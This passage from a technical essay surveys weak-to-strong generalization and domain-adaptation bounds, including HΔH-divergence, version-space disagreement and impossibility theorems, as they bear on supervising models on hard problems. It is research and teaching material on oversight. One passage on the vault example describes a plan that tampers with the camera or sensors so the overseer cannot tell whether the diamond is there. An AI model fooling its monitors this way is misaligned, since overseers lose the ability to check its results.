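where the ceiling is the accuracy that the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A perfect imitator of the supervisor recovers none of it.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap. On 22 language tasks, the largest student with the smallest supervisor recovered a median of about 25%. That rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.

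They also tested directly whether the structure of the errors matters. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computed for science questions. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels, as the formula for random noise predicts.

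In an even more extreme test, they added the weak model's answer to the text of every question, which made imitation trivial. The share of the gap recovered fell to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks. Even with the confidence term, it averaged only about 5%.

This suggests that the students in the main experiments did well partly because they were bad at copying their supervisors. Burns and colleagues expect a student trained in the plain way on unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. However, Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which may make human errors much easier for them to imitate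 than a small model's errors were for these students.

An appendix by the same team describes training on easy examples with correct labels and testing on hard ones as a classic case of covariate shift, and their main experiments as closer to concept shift with noisy labels. They were unsure which is more relevant to supervising very capable models. They also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

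Later research has focused on which errors a student inherits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, cite evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

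Li and Cai's own theory explains why, for squared error and students that are linear in the labels. Split the supervisor's error e into a part Pe that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the simplest case, the student's risk is

A + ‖Pe‖²,

where A is the risk it would have with clean labels and ‖Pe‖² is the mean square of the part it can represent. The student filters out the rest. In one of their examples the supervisors have a mean squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's risk is 3 in one world and 6 in the other.

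Unlabeled problems are not enough to determine whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different correct answers. Training a student on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in the first case and raises it by 1 in the second. Telling the cases apart requires some clean labels, which may not exist for hard problems. The theory also does not cover the usual way of training large models, which adjusts the whole network and is not linear in the labels.

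*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats weak-to-strong generalization as drawing out a feature that the strong model learned in pretraining. In its analysis, the weak model's errors limit how accurately the strong model can pick up that feature.

*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict, from the weak teacher's internal activations, which of its labels are correct. The student trains only on the labels that pass this filter, then becomes the teacher for the next round. According to the paper, earlier weak supervision produced students better than their teachers but did not close the gap to training on correct answers. The filtered labels are more accurate, but they probably come mostly from problems the teacher found easy, so filtering replaces a shift in the labels with a shift in the problems.

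### When the description leaves something out

Concept shift can also arise when every label is correct, if the model's input omits something that matters only in hard problems. Suppose the input includes only the last three digits of each number in a sum. For numbers up to 999, this omits nothing, and the answer to 345 + 100 is 445. But the hard sum 12,345 + 20,100 also appears as 345 + 100, and its answer is 32,445. The same input therefore has different correct answers in easy and hard problems, even though the rules of addition are the same.

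Checking the inputs would not reveal this shift, because the last three digits of a random five-digit number are uniform between 000 and 999, just like the easy numbers. The density ratio over the inputs is therefore exactly 1 everywhere, and the two distributions overlap perfectly. Yet a model that adds the digits it sees gets every easy sum right and every hard sum wrong.

The vault example has the same structure. In simple scenarios, the video shows whether the diamond is there. Once someone can tamper with the camera, the same video can appear whether or not the diamond is there. More sensors may help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those as well.

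A model can also create the problem by learning an internal representation that discards information. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A single rule, which assigns 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere, is correct for both.

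Suppose a representation maps each source input x to x + 1 and each target input x to x − 1. Both sets of inputs are then uniform between 0 and 1, so they overlap completely. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Because the two domains have opposite labels at every point, any rule that uses only the new representation is right on one and wrong on the other. Its source and target risks add up to 1, so a model with no errors on the source is wrong on the entire target. Giving hard problems the same representation as easy ones can therefore turn a covariate shift into a concept shift.

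### Measuring the two shifts separately

It would be useful to measure how much of a difficulty shift is of each kind. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on target risk with a separate term for concept shift,

min{ E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| },

where f_S and f_T are the source and target labeling rules and E_S and E_T are averages over the two distributions.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this term is not well defined without overlap. The source data determine f_S only on problems that the source can produce, so the values of f_S elsewhere are arbitrary. In the original form of the example above, both averages are 1/2 if f_S is "1 above −1/2" and f_T is "1 below 3/2", but 0 if f_S and f_T are both the single rule that is correct everywhere. The labeled data are the same in either case.

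Chen and Xia avoid this by never asking what the source rule would say about a target problem. They match source problems with target problems so as to minimize

average distance between matched problems + β · H,

where H measures how far the matching departs from random pairing and β ≥ 0 sets the weight of that penalty. The minimum is their measure of covariate shift, S_Cov. Their measure of concept shift, S_Cpt, is the average distance between the labels of the matched problems. These appear in the bound

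R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + L_h L′ S_Cov + L S_Cpt.

Here R is an average loss, L_h limits how fast the prediction changes with the input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the label.

Both measures are defined even when the two distributions do not overlap, and Chen and Xia prove that S_Cpt has a unique value whenever β is positive. In the same example, every possible matching has an average distance of 2, so with β = 0 all matchings are equally good. S_Cpt can then be anything from 0 to 1, because matching x with 1 − x always pairs equal labels and matching x with x + 2 always pairs opposite ones. With any positive β, random pairing is the only best matching, and S_Cpt is 1/2.

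However, a value of 1/2 is misleading about whether the rule changed, because one rule labels all of the data correctly. The measure compares labels at different inputs, so it also picks up ordinary differences between answers. In the addition example, every five-digit sum has a larger answer than every short sum, so S_Cpt is the difference between the average answers, 109,999 − 999 = 109,000, however we match the problems. If a supervisor then labels the five-digit sums and gives answers that are 10 too low on 30% of them, the rule has changed, but S_Cpt falls to 108,997.

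The bound still holds, since it needs only a limit on how much the loss can change. In Chen and Xia's experiments, the estimated bound followed the true error closely for predicting the stability of enzymes from new families, and more loosely for recognizing objects in pictures of different styles. But their estimate of S_Cpt uses labeled samples from both distributions. If the only labels for hard problems come from the supervisor, the estimate measures the distance to the supervisor's labels, and the bound limits how often the model disagrees with the supervisor.

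For supervision, the most important concept shift is between the supervisor's labels and the correct answers to the same hard problems. Because the inputs are identical, overlap is not an issue. With β = 0, Chen and Xia's measure then reduces to the share of the supervisor's labels that are wrong, which is 0.3 for the supervisor in the table. Estimating this share requires correct answers to a sample of hard problems.

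## Bounds based on the divergence between easy and hard problems

Hard problems are usually available even when nobody can supply correct answers to them, so a learner can compare them with the easy ones. The best-known bound in domain adaptation theory uses such a comparison. Its measure of the difference between S and T is always finite, unlike a density ratio, so the bound holds even when the two distributions don't overlap.

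If the correct answers are the same under both distributions, the risks of a rule h on T and S are the probabilities T(A) and S(A), where A is the set of problems h gets wrong. The two risks therefore differ by at most the *total variation distance*, which is the largest value of |T(B) − S(B)| over all sets of problems B. This distance equals 1 whenever S and T have no problems in common, so it gives no useful bound when easy and hard problems are cleanly separated. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. They overcome both limitations by considering only the sets on which rules in H can differ.

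### The bound and its proof

The *HΔH-divergence* is

D(S, T) = max |Pr_T[h ≠ h′] − Pr_S[h ≠ h′]| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The divergence is the largest difference, for any two rules in H, between how often they disagree on hard problems and how often they disagree on easy ones. The definition uses pairs because a rule's errors are its disagreements with the true rule. Since the true rule is unknown, the definition covers every rule in H that might be the true one.

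Suppose H contains only ordinary addition and a rule that keeps only the last four digits of the answer. These two rules agree on every short sum and disagree on every five-digit sum, so D = 1. If H instead contains ordinary addition and a rule whose answers are always 1 too high, the two rules disagree on every sum, short or long, so D = 0.

The bound also needs the *joint error*

λ = min [R_S(h) + R_T(h)] over all h in H,

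which is small only if a single rule does well on both easy and hard problems. Every h in H then satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D(S, T) + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for errors. Let h* be the rule that achieves the minimum in λ. If h is wrong on a problem, then either h* is wrong on it too or h and h* disagree, so

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*].

By the definition of D, replacing T with S in the last term changes it by at most D:

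R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + Pr_S[h ≠ h*] + D(S, T).

Finally, if h and h* disagree on an easy problem, at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_S[h ≠ h*] ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). The two risks of h* add up to λ, which completes the proof.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published the first bound of this form in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). They defined the divergence using sets on which a single rule outputs "yes", although their proof compares sets on which two rules disagree. The later version by Ben-David and colleagues uses the disagreement sets throughout.

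Either a large D or a large λ can account for complete failure on the target. The last-four-digits rule has R_S = 0 and R_T = 1, and if H also contains addition, D = 1 and λ = 0. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, a representation gives easy and hard inputs the same distribution but opposite labels, so D = 0 and λ = 1. A rule with no source errors is again wrong on the whole target, and in both cases the bound equals the target error of 1.

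### What can be estimated without hard labels

Labeled easy problems are enough to estimate R_S(h). Unlabeled problems of both kinds are enough to estimate D, because nobody needs the right answer to see whether two rules disagree. With m′ unlabeled problems from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues show that the price of using an estimate is an extra term in the bound of

4√[(2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′],

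where d is the VC dimension of H. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.20 for 100,000 problems of each kind and 0.07 for a million.

To estimate the divergence, one trains a classifier to separate easy problems from hard ones. Each candidate classifier corresponds to a pair h, h′ and labels a problem "hard" exactly when h and h′ disagree on it. If the best such classifier has error rate e on an equal mix of easy and hard problems, the estimated divergence is 1 − 2e. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it makes no errors.

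In practice, nobody can be sure they have found the best classifier. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* notes that even for linear classifiers, approximating the lowest possible error is NP-hard. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing the divergence is computationally hard in general. A classifier worse than the best one gives too low an estimate of D, so the bound computed from it may be false.

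The joint error λ is a more fundamental obstacle, because it includes the risk of h* on hard problems. Suppose that every rule in H outputs at most four digits. The best rule is perfect on short sums and wrong on every five-digit sum, so λ = 1, but this cannot be detected from short sums. In ordinary learning, a high training error reveals that the class is unsuitable. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that domain adaptation lacks this safeguard, and they assume that λ is small because in most realistic problems the labeling function is about equally simple on both domains. That is plausible when adapting a spam filter to a new user, but less so for difficulty shifts, where hard problems may require methods that easy ones do not.

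Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) observe in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that deriving an upper limit on λ from other data is equivalent to the original problem, since it means finding a rule and showing that it does well on the target. They reviewed 25 published bounds and found that 22 contain a term of this kind, which unlabeled target data cannot determine. Two of the other three avoid it only if the distributions overlap and the labeling rule stays the same. None of the 25 papers had computed the value of its whole bound.

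Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds for neural networks that classified digits and X-ray images, on tasks where the distributions did overlap. All four bounds exceeded 1, mostly because of their finite-sample terms. Using part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the analysis made some of them informative. The tightest bound whose terms could all be measured used importance weights, which are useless when hard problems never occur in training.

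### Discrepancy for other kinds of error

Counting disagreements treats an answer that is off by 1 the same as one that is off by 100,000. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to other loss functions. Write L_S(h, h′) for the average loss between the answers of two rules on S, and L_T(h, h′) for the same on T. Their *discrepancy* is

disc(S, T) = max |L_T(h, h′) − L_S(h, h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

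If the loss is 1 for different answers and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy is the HΔH-divergence. Suppose instead that the loss is the absolute difference between two answers, and that H contains ordinary addition and a rule that is 1 too high on every sum above 10,000. The HΔH-divergence is 1, its maximum. The discrepancy is also 1, but here that is an average error of 1 on answers that average about 110,000. Replacing the second rule with the last-four-digits rule raises the discrepancy to about 105,000.

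When the true rule belongs to H, the definition immediately gives

|R_T(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ disc(S, T)

for any loss, because h and the true rule are one of the pairs. When it does not, the main bound requires a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Squared error does not: the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going by way of 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2. For a suitable loss, let h_S and h_T be the best rules in H for the two distributions, and f_T the labeling rule on the target. Then

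L_T(h, f_T) ≤ L_T(h_T, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + L_S(h_S, h_T).

In the bound by Mansour and colleagues, the risk of the best target rule and its distance from the best source rule replace λ. This can make the bound much tighter. If H contains a single rule, with risk 0.2 on both distributions, the bound with λ gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6, while the bound by Mansour and colleagues gives the correct value, 0.2. Neither bound is always tighter. Mohri's lecture slides, *Domain Adaptation*, later replaced h_S and h_T with the pair of rules that minimizes the bound, which makes it never looser than the bound with λ.

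Mansour and colleagues also propose reweighting the labeled problems to minimize the discrepancy. Reweighting cannot fully correct for hard problems missing from the labeled set. Suppose two rules in H disagree only in a region that contains 40% of the hard problems and none of the easy ones. The discrepancy is then at least 0.4 under any weighting of the easy problems.

### Circles and thresholds

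When the easy and hard distributions have disjoint supports, their total variation distance is 1, but their HΔH-divergence can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It is 0 for Hanneke and Kpotufe's spheres in two dimensions. Suppose the easy points are uniform on a circle of radius 1, the hard points are uniform on a circle of radius 10 with the same center, and each rule in H is a line through that center. Any two of these lines disagree on the same fraction of both circles (10% if they cross at 18 degrees), so D = 0. If the true rule is one of these lines, λ is also 0, and the bound reduces to R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h).

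This result depends on H. If H contains all lines, not only those through the center, the divergence for the same points is at least 0.94. Two vertical lines touch the small circle, one on its left side and one on its right. One rule in H labels everything to the right of the right-hand line "yes", and another labels everything to the left of the left-hand line "yes". Both rules label the whole small circle "no", but they disagree on 94% of the large one.

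At the other extreme, suppose the problems are points on a line, with easy ones uniform between 0 and 1 and hard ones uniform between 1 and 2. Each rule in H has a threshold t and outputs "yes" exactly when x is at least t. The rules with thresholds 1 and 2 agree on all the easy problems and disagree on all the hard ones, so D = 1. The bound is then at least 1, which makes it useless because no risk can exceed 1.

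Whether transfer works depends on where the true threshold is. If it is 0.5, the easy labels change from "no" to "yes" there, and a learner with enough data finds a threshold close to it. The correct answer to every hard problem is then "yes". Any rule with a source risk below 0.5 has a threshold below 1, so even a fairly inaccurate rule gets all the hard problems right.

If the true threshold is 1.5, the answer to every easy problem is "no", and every threshold from 1 upward fits the easy problems perfectly. A learner that picks 1 or 2 gets half of the hard problems wrong, and more data on easy problems won't help. Yet S, T, H, D and λ are all the same as with a true threshold of 0.5, and the learned rule has no source errors in either case. Any bound that uses only these quantities therefore has the same value in both cases.

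### Version-space disagreement

What distinguishes the two cases is which rules the easy labels rule out. The rules in H that fit the easy data perfectly make up the *version space*. *Version-space disagreement* is

V = max Pr_T[h ≠ h′] over all h, h′ in H with R_S(h) = R_S(h′) = 0.

If the true threshold is 0.5, the version space contains only that threshold, so V = 0. If the true threshold is 1.5, the version space contains the thresholds 1 and 2, which disagree on every hard problem, so V = 1.

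If the true rule is in H, it is also in the version space, so any rule that fits the easy data has a target risk of at most the version-space disagreement V. The worst such rule has a risk of at least V/2, because some two rules in the version space disagree on a share V of hard problems. On each of those problems, at least one of the two is wrong, so their risks add up to at least V.

| Rules in H | True rule | HΔH-divergence | Version-space disagreement | Worst target risk of a rule that fits the easy data |
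|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines through the center | A line through the center | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All lines | A line through the center | At least 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the true line cuts the small circle at two opposite points. A line that classifies the whole small circle correctly must pass through the same two points, so the easy labels determine the line completely.

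Real labels contain mistakes, and often no rule fits them perfectly. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, therefore allow rules with source risk up to some r. Their *localized discrepancy* D_r is the largest value of Pr_T[h ≠ h′] − Pr_S[h ≠ h′] over pairs of such rules, and at r = 0 it equals V. If r is greater than λ, every rule with source risk at most r satisfies

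R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D_r + λ.

The earlier proof still works because h* has a source risk of at most λ and so is among the allowed rules. With the true threshold at 0.5, D_r is 0 for every r below 0.5 and jumps to 1 at r = 0.5, where thresholds of 1 and above become allowed.

Choosing r is difficult because λ is unknown. If r is too small, the set may exclude the rule that does well on both distributions, and if r is too large, the divergence grows. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) discusses the same trade-off for a related measure. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) argues that local discrepancies cannot be estimated at all in standard domain adaptation. This is too pessimistic for thresholds with perfect labels, where estimating the discrepancy only requires counting the hard problems between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" in the training data. For neural networks,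 finding the set of good rules is a difficult search, and Breitholtz and Johansson class such bounds as intractable for that reason.

Unlike D, the localized discrepancy depends on the direction of transfer. If the true threshold is 0.5 and the training data come from [1, 2] instead of [0, 1], every training label is "yes" and V = 1. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other is concentrated near the true threshold of 0.5, say between 0.45 and 0.55. The HΔH-divergence is 0.9 in both directions. From the narrow distribution to the wide one, the localized discrepancy is 0 for every r below 0.25. From the wide distribution to the narrow one, it is 0.18 for r = 0.01, because a small error in the threshold affects a large share of the borderline cases.

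This matters for difficulty shifts because hard yes-or-no problems are often the borderline ones. Suppose the easy problems lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1, and the hard ones between 0.4 and 0.6. Then any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 fits the easy labels, and V = 1. Training on the easy problems therefore doesn't determine the answers to the hard ones, which are the ones people need help with.

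Two related measures use the version space differently. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) considers the *disagreement region*, the set of problems on which at least two rules in the version space disagree. Its probability can be much larger than V. For example, if each rule in the version space is wrong on a different single hard problem, any two rules rarely disagree, but the region may contain every hard problem. The *weak modulus* in *Help Me Help You* is the largest amount by which a rule's target risk can exceed the lowest in H when its source risk is within ε of the lowest in H. As ε shrinks, the modulus approaches 0 when the true threshold is 0.5, and approaches 0.5 when the true threshold is 1.5. The modulus is the sharpest of these measures, but computing it requires answers to the hard problems, while V requires only unlabeled ones.

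### Classes that can separate easy problems from hard ones

Large neural networks can compute many functions, which tends to push the divergence to its maximum. Let h be any rule that fits the easy data, and suppose some simple test, such as counting digits, separates easy problems from hard ones. If H also contains the rule "answer like h on easy problems and differently on hard ones", the two rules never disagree on S and always disagree on T, so D = 1. A network that can both add and count digits could presumably combine the two abilities in this way.

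Localization does not help here, because both rules fit the easy data and so belong to the version space. V is therefore also 1. Version-space disagreement improves on the HΔH-divergence when the easy labels eliminate the rules that make the divergence large, as they do for thresholds and lines, but no amount of easy data can eliminate a rule because of its separate branch for hard problems.

Ben-David and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an early part-of-speech tagging experiment, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. Using about 3 million features for each word and its context, a linear classifier told the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time, which gives a divergence of about 0.90. The tagger's error on the biomedical text was 25%. Compressing the features to 200 numbers by random projection reduced the divergence to 0.11 but raised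 the error to 56%, because the projection discarded information the tagger needed. A compression method that grouped features by how they behaved in both kinds of text gave almost the same divergence as random projection, but an error of 22%.

A low divergence is useful only if the representation keeps the information that determines the answer. Many later methods train a network so that no classifier can distinguish source from target by the network's internal features. This can raise λ while lowering the divergence, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues, and only the divergence can be estimated without labels for the hard problems.

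### How pessimistic the bounds are

Critics object that these bounds predict failure in many cases where transfer works. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, easy problems are distributed uniformly between 0 and 2, hard ones uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 0.5. The HΔH-divergence is 0.5, so the bound can never fall below 0.5, even though the source covers the target. But a rule's target risk is at most twice its source risk, so the learned rule's target risk goes to zero as training data accumulate. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) says such analyses are often "overly pessimistic" when the target has completely different support from the source but is related to it in some deeper way.

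Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, identify two sources of this pessimism. The HΔH-divergence covers every pair of rules in H, although people care only about the model they have trained. It also allows for the worst possible true rule, although nature does not choose the true rule to make the model fail. They start from an identity for a trained model h and the true rule f,

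R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Pr_T[h ≠ f] − Pr_S[h ≠ f].

Since f is unknown, these bounds use a *critic*, a simple rule chosen to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They assume that disagreement with h increases from source to target by at least as much for the critic as for f. In the threshold example with a trained threshold of 0.5, the best critic has a threshold of 2. It disagrees with the model on all hard problems and half of the easy ones, which limits the target risk to 0.5. This is better than 1, but not as good as version-space disagreement, which gives the correct value of 0.

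The method worked well on 11 image datasets. For models trained without forcing source and target features to look alike, its limits held in 99% of cases when the critics used the model's output scores, and were off by an average of 15 percentage points. When the critics used the model's full internal features, the limits held in all cases but were off by an average of 28 points. Four methods that predict accuracy without aiming for a guarantee were off by only 7 to 11 points, but underestimated the error in at least 70% of cases. When the training did force the features to look alike, the limits based on output scores held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training hides the differences that a critic relies on.

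The reply to the critics is that the bounds are tight in the worst case. In the threshold example with D = 1, let the true threshold be 2 and the learned one 1. Then R_S = 0, λ = 0 and R_T = 1, which equals the bound. The bound is loose for a true threshold of 0.5 only because it doesn't take into account where the easy labels change. Version-space disagreement uses that information and is within a factor of 2 of the worst-case risk. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also call λ a necessary benchmark when the training and test distributions can be arbitrary. Any further improvement requires assumptions about the true rule or about how the learner chooses among the rules that fit. Rosenfeld and Garg accept this, and regard the simplicity of their assumption as its main advantage.

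The critics are right that a bound of 1 does not mean the model will fail, but near-total failure is less unusual under difficulty shifts than the image experiments suggest. Rosenfeld and Garg ask when anyone ever sees a test accuracy of exactly 0%, which a worst-case true rule would produce. Shintani's adding model came close to that on the simplest three-digit sums. Near-zero accuracy is easier to reach in addition than on yes-or-no questions because addition has many possible answers, but it still means that the model had learned almost nothing useful about the longer sums.

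The worst case is also more realistic when a plausible second rule fits the easy data. With the supervisor who errs only on a fixed 30% of hard questions, if H contains both the rule that predicts the supervisor's answers and the rule that predicts the true answers, V is at least 0.3. If the critics also include both rules, Rosenfeld and Garg's method gives a limit of at least 30%, whichever rule the model has learned.

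## Why labels on easy problems cannot by themselves settle the answers to hard ones

When two rules both fit the easy data but disagree on the hard problems, no learning method, existing or future, can determine from that data alone which rule is right about the hard problems, even with a tighter bound.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose that two labeling rules for yes-or-no problems, f and g, give the same answer to every easy problem and opposite answers to every hard one. The learner gets labeled easy problems from S and unlabeled hard problems from T. Because f and g agree on S, any labeled sample is equally likely whether f or g is correct. So is any sample of hard problems, since it contains no answers. The learner's data therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the rule h that the learner outputs, even if it makes random choices.

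On each hard problem, h agrees with exactly one of f and g. Write R_T(h; f) for its target risk if f is correct and R_T(h; g) for its target risk if g is correct. Then

R_T(h; f) + R_T(h; g) = 1.

This is true of every output, so it is also true on average over the data and the learner's random choices. At least one of the two average risks is therefore 1/2 or more. The argument does not depend on sample size, computing power or network architecture.

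The rules don't have to disagree on every hard problem. If they disagree on a share v, the two risks add up to at least v, so at least one of them averages v/2 or more. For example, many computers can do 16-bit addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 65,536. Adding two numbers of up to three digits never reaches that limit, but adding two five-digit numbers does about 87% of the time. Someone who sees only the short additions from an unfamiliar machine cannot tell whether it has the limit. Whatever they predict for the five-digit additions, they will on average be wrong on at least about 44% of them in at least one of the two cases.

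Therefore, if any rule that fits the easy data might be the true one, no learner can guarantee an average target risk below V/2, where V is the version-space disagreement. In the threshold example with every easy label "no", V = 1, and a learner that picks the middle threshold of 1.5 achieves this limit because it is wrong on at most half of the hard problems.

The premises fail if the training data includes a labeled hard problem that separates f from g, or if the learner has other information that depends on which rule is correct, such as a manual for the adding machine. The argument also doesn't show that any particular learner fails in practice. A learner built to prefer ordinary addition gets every long sum right if ordinary addition is correct, but it succeeds because of that preference, since the easy labels fit both rules equally well.

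### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used this argument to test three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence D and a small joint error λ. They proved that covariate shift plus only one of the other two does not guarantee successful learning.

The two theorems have the same form. For every ε > 0, there are a labeled source S and an unlabeled target T such that, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labeling of T satisfies covariate shift, keeps the chosen quantity (λ or D) at or below ε, and gives the learner a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Only the choice between two labelings of T depends on the learner. The theorem about D covers any class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. The theorem about λ covers thresholds, linear boundaries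 and some other classes.

### Odd and even points

The construction for a small D uses 12 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from left to right. T is uniform over the six odd-numbered points and S over the six even-numbered ones. As before, each rule in H outputs "yes" at and above some threshold. Two such rules disagree exactly on the points between their thresholds, and the counts of odd-numbered and even-numbered points there differ by at most one. Each point has probability 1/6 under its distribution, so D is only 1/6.

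Suppose every source point has the label "yes". If the correct answer at every target point is also "yes", a threshold to the left of all the points labels every point correctly, and λ = 0. If the correct answer at every target point is "no", the best threshold gets all the source points but only one target point right, so λ = 5/6. With 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points, D falls to 0.001, while λ is either 0 or 0.999, depending on the target answers.

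The learner sees only "yes" labels in both cases. The obvious guess is "yes" everywhere, which is right in one case and wrong on the entire target in the other. This happens even though H contains a perfect rule for the source and a perfect rule for the target in both cases. H may still lack a single rule that does well on both domains.

Covariate shift holds trivially in both cases because S and T have no points in common, so a single function can label all 12 points, whatever the target answers are. When easy and hard problems don't overlap, the assumption that correct answers don't change between them is therefore true but gives the learner no information. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the assumption is weak even with overlap if there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones. The same input is then unlikely to occur in both samples, so almost any labels are consistent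 with the assumption.

They also note that giving each missing point a tiny source probability barely changes the problem. Suppose the target points have a total probability of one in a billion under S. A sample of a million source problems then has a 0.1% chance of including any of them, so the worse of the two average risks is still at least 0.4995.

Subtle problems can have a labeling that flips at every point, even though such a labeling looks contrived. A program with a well-hidden flaw may look almost the same as a sound one but should get the opposite verdict. If the easy examples are sound programs and the hard ones are near-copies with hidden flaws, the two distributions are very similar in overall appearance, and a learner that judges by overall appearance approves every program.

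### When reweighting rescues one task and ruins another

To show that a small λ is not enough, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues start from a pair of tasks. These tasks also undermine reweighting, which Mansour and colleagues had proposed to make the labeled problems resemble the target. Let S be uniform between 0 and 1, and T uniform between 0.9 and 1. The source labels are "no" up to 0.7, "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "no" from 0.9 to 1.

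No threshold fits all of these labels. The best is 0.7, which is wrong only between 0.9 and 1 and has a source risk of 0.1. Ordinary training finds this threshold, which answers "yes" to every target problem. Reweighting instead puts all the weight on the source problems between 0.9 and 1. Their labels are all "no", so the learner moves its threshold close to 1 and answers "no" to nearly every target problem.

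| Correct answer to the target problems | λ | Target risk after ordinary training | Target risk after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No", as in the source labels | 0.2 | 1 | Close to 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.1 | 0 | Close to 1 |

Both tasks have the same labeled source problems, the same unlabeled target problems, and a D of 0.9. A practitioner therefore cannot use any test on these data to determine whether to reweight.

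As it stands, the "yes" task violates covariate shift, since the same inputs have different labels in S and T. The proof fixes this with the alternating points. Between 0.9 and 1, the source now produces only even-numbered points, all labeled "no", and the target produces only odd-numbered points. The two distributions no longer share any points, so either labeling of the target satisfies covariate shift. λ is still at most 0.2, and the two target risks of any rule still sum to 1.

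When the easy and hard problems don't overlap, reweighting for a difficulty shift usually means giving more weight to the hardest of the easy problems. This makes sense if they resemble the hard problems in the ways that determine the answer, but in the "yes" task, the easy problems closest to the hard ones are the misleading ones.

### What the two conditions achieve together

A small D and a small λ together do guarantee success, and ordinary training is enough. The rule that achieves λ has a source risk of at most λ, so with enough data the learner finds a rule whose source risk is not much higher. Substituting this into the bound R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + λ gives

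R_T(h) ≤ D + 2λ + sampling error.

If D and λ are both 0.01, the target risk is at most 3% plus the sampling error. This guarantee does not depend on covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues call that assumption in a sense irrelevant in this setting, because it cannot replace either of the other conditions and is redundant when both hold.

They also describe a small D and a small λ as necessary, which is true only in a limited sense. If either condition is missing, learning fails on some tasks but succeeds on others, such as the earlier threshold example with D = 1 and a true threshold of 0.5.

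It can fail when H contains both ordinary addition and the last-four-digits rule, in which case D is also 1. Whichever rule is correct, λ is 0, but the learner has no data that shows which one it is.

### Averaging over every possible labeling

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which are older than the 2010 theorems, average over all possible labelings instead of comparing two. David Wolpert proved the best-known version for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on unseen inputs for as many target functions as B does. This applies to losses such as zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

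The theorem applies even to algorithms that seem absurd. Cross-validation tests several methods on held-out training data and picks the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the two have the same expected error on unseen inputs if all target functions are equally likely.

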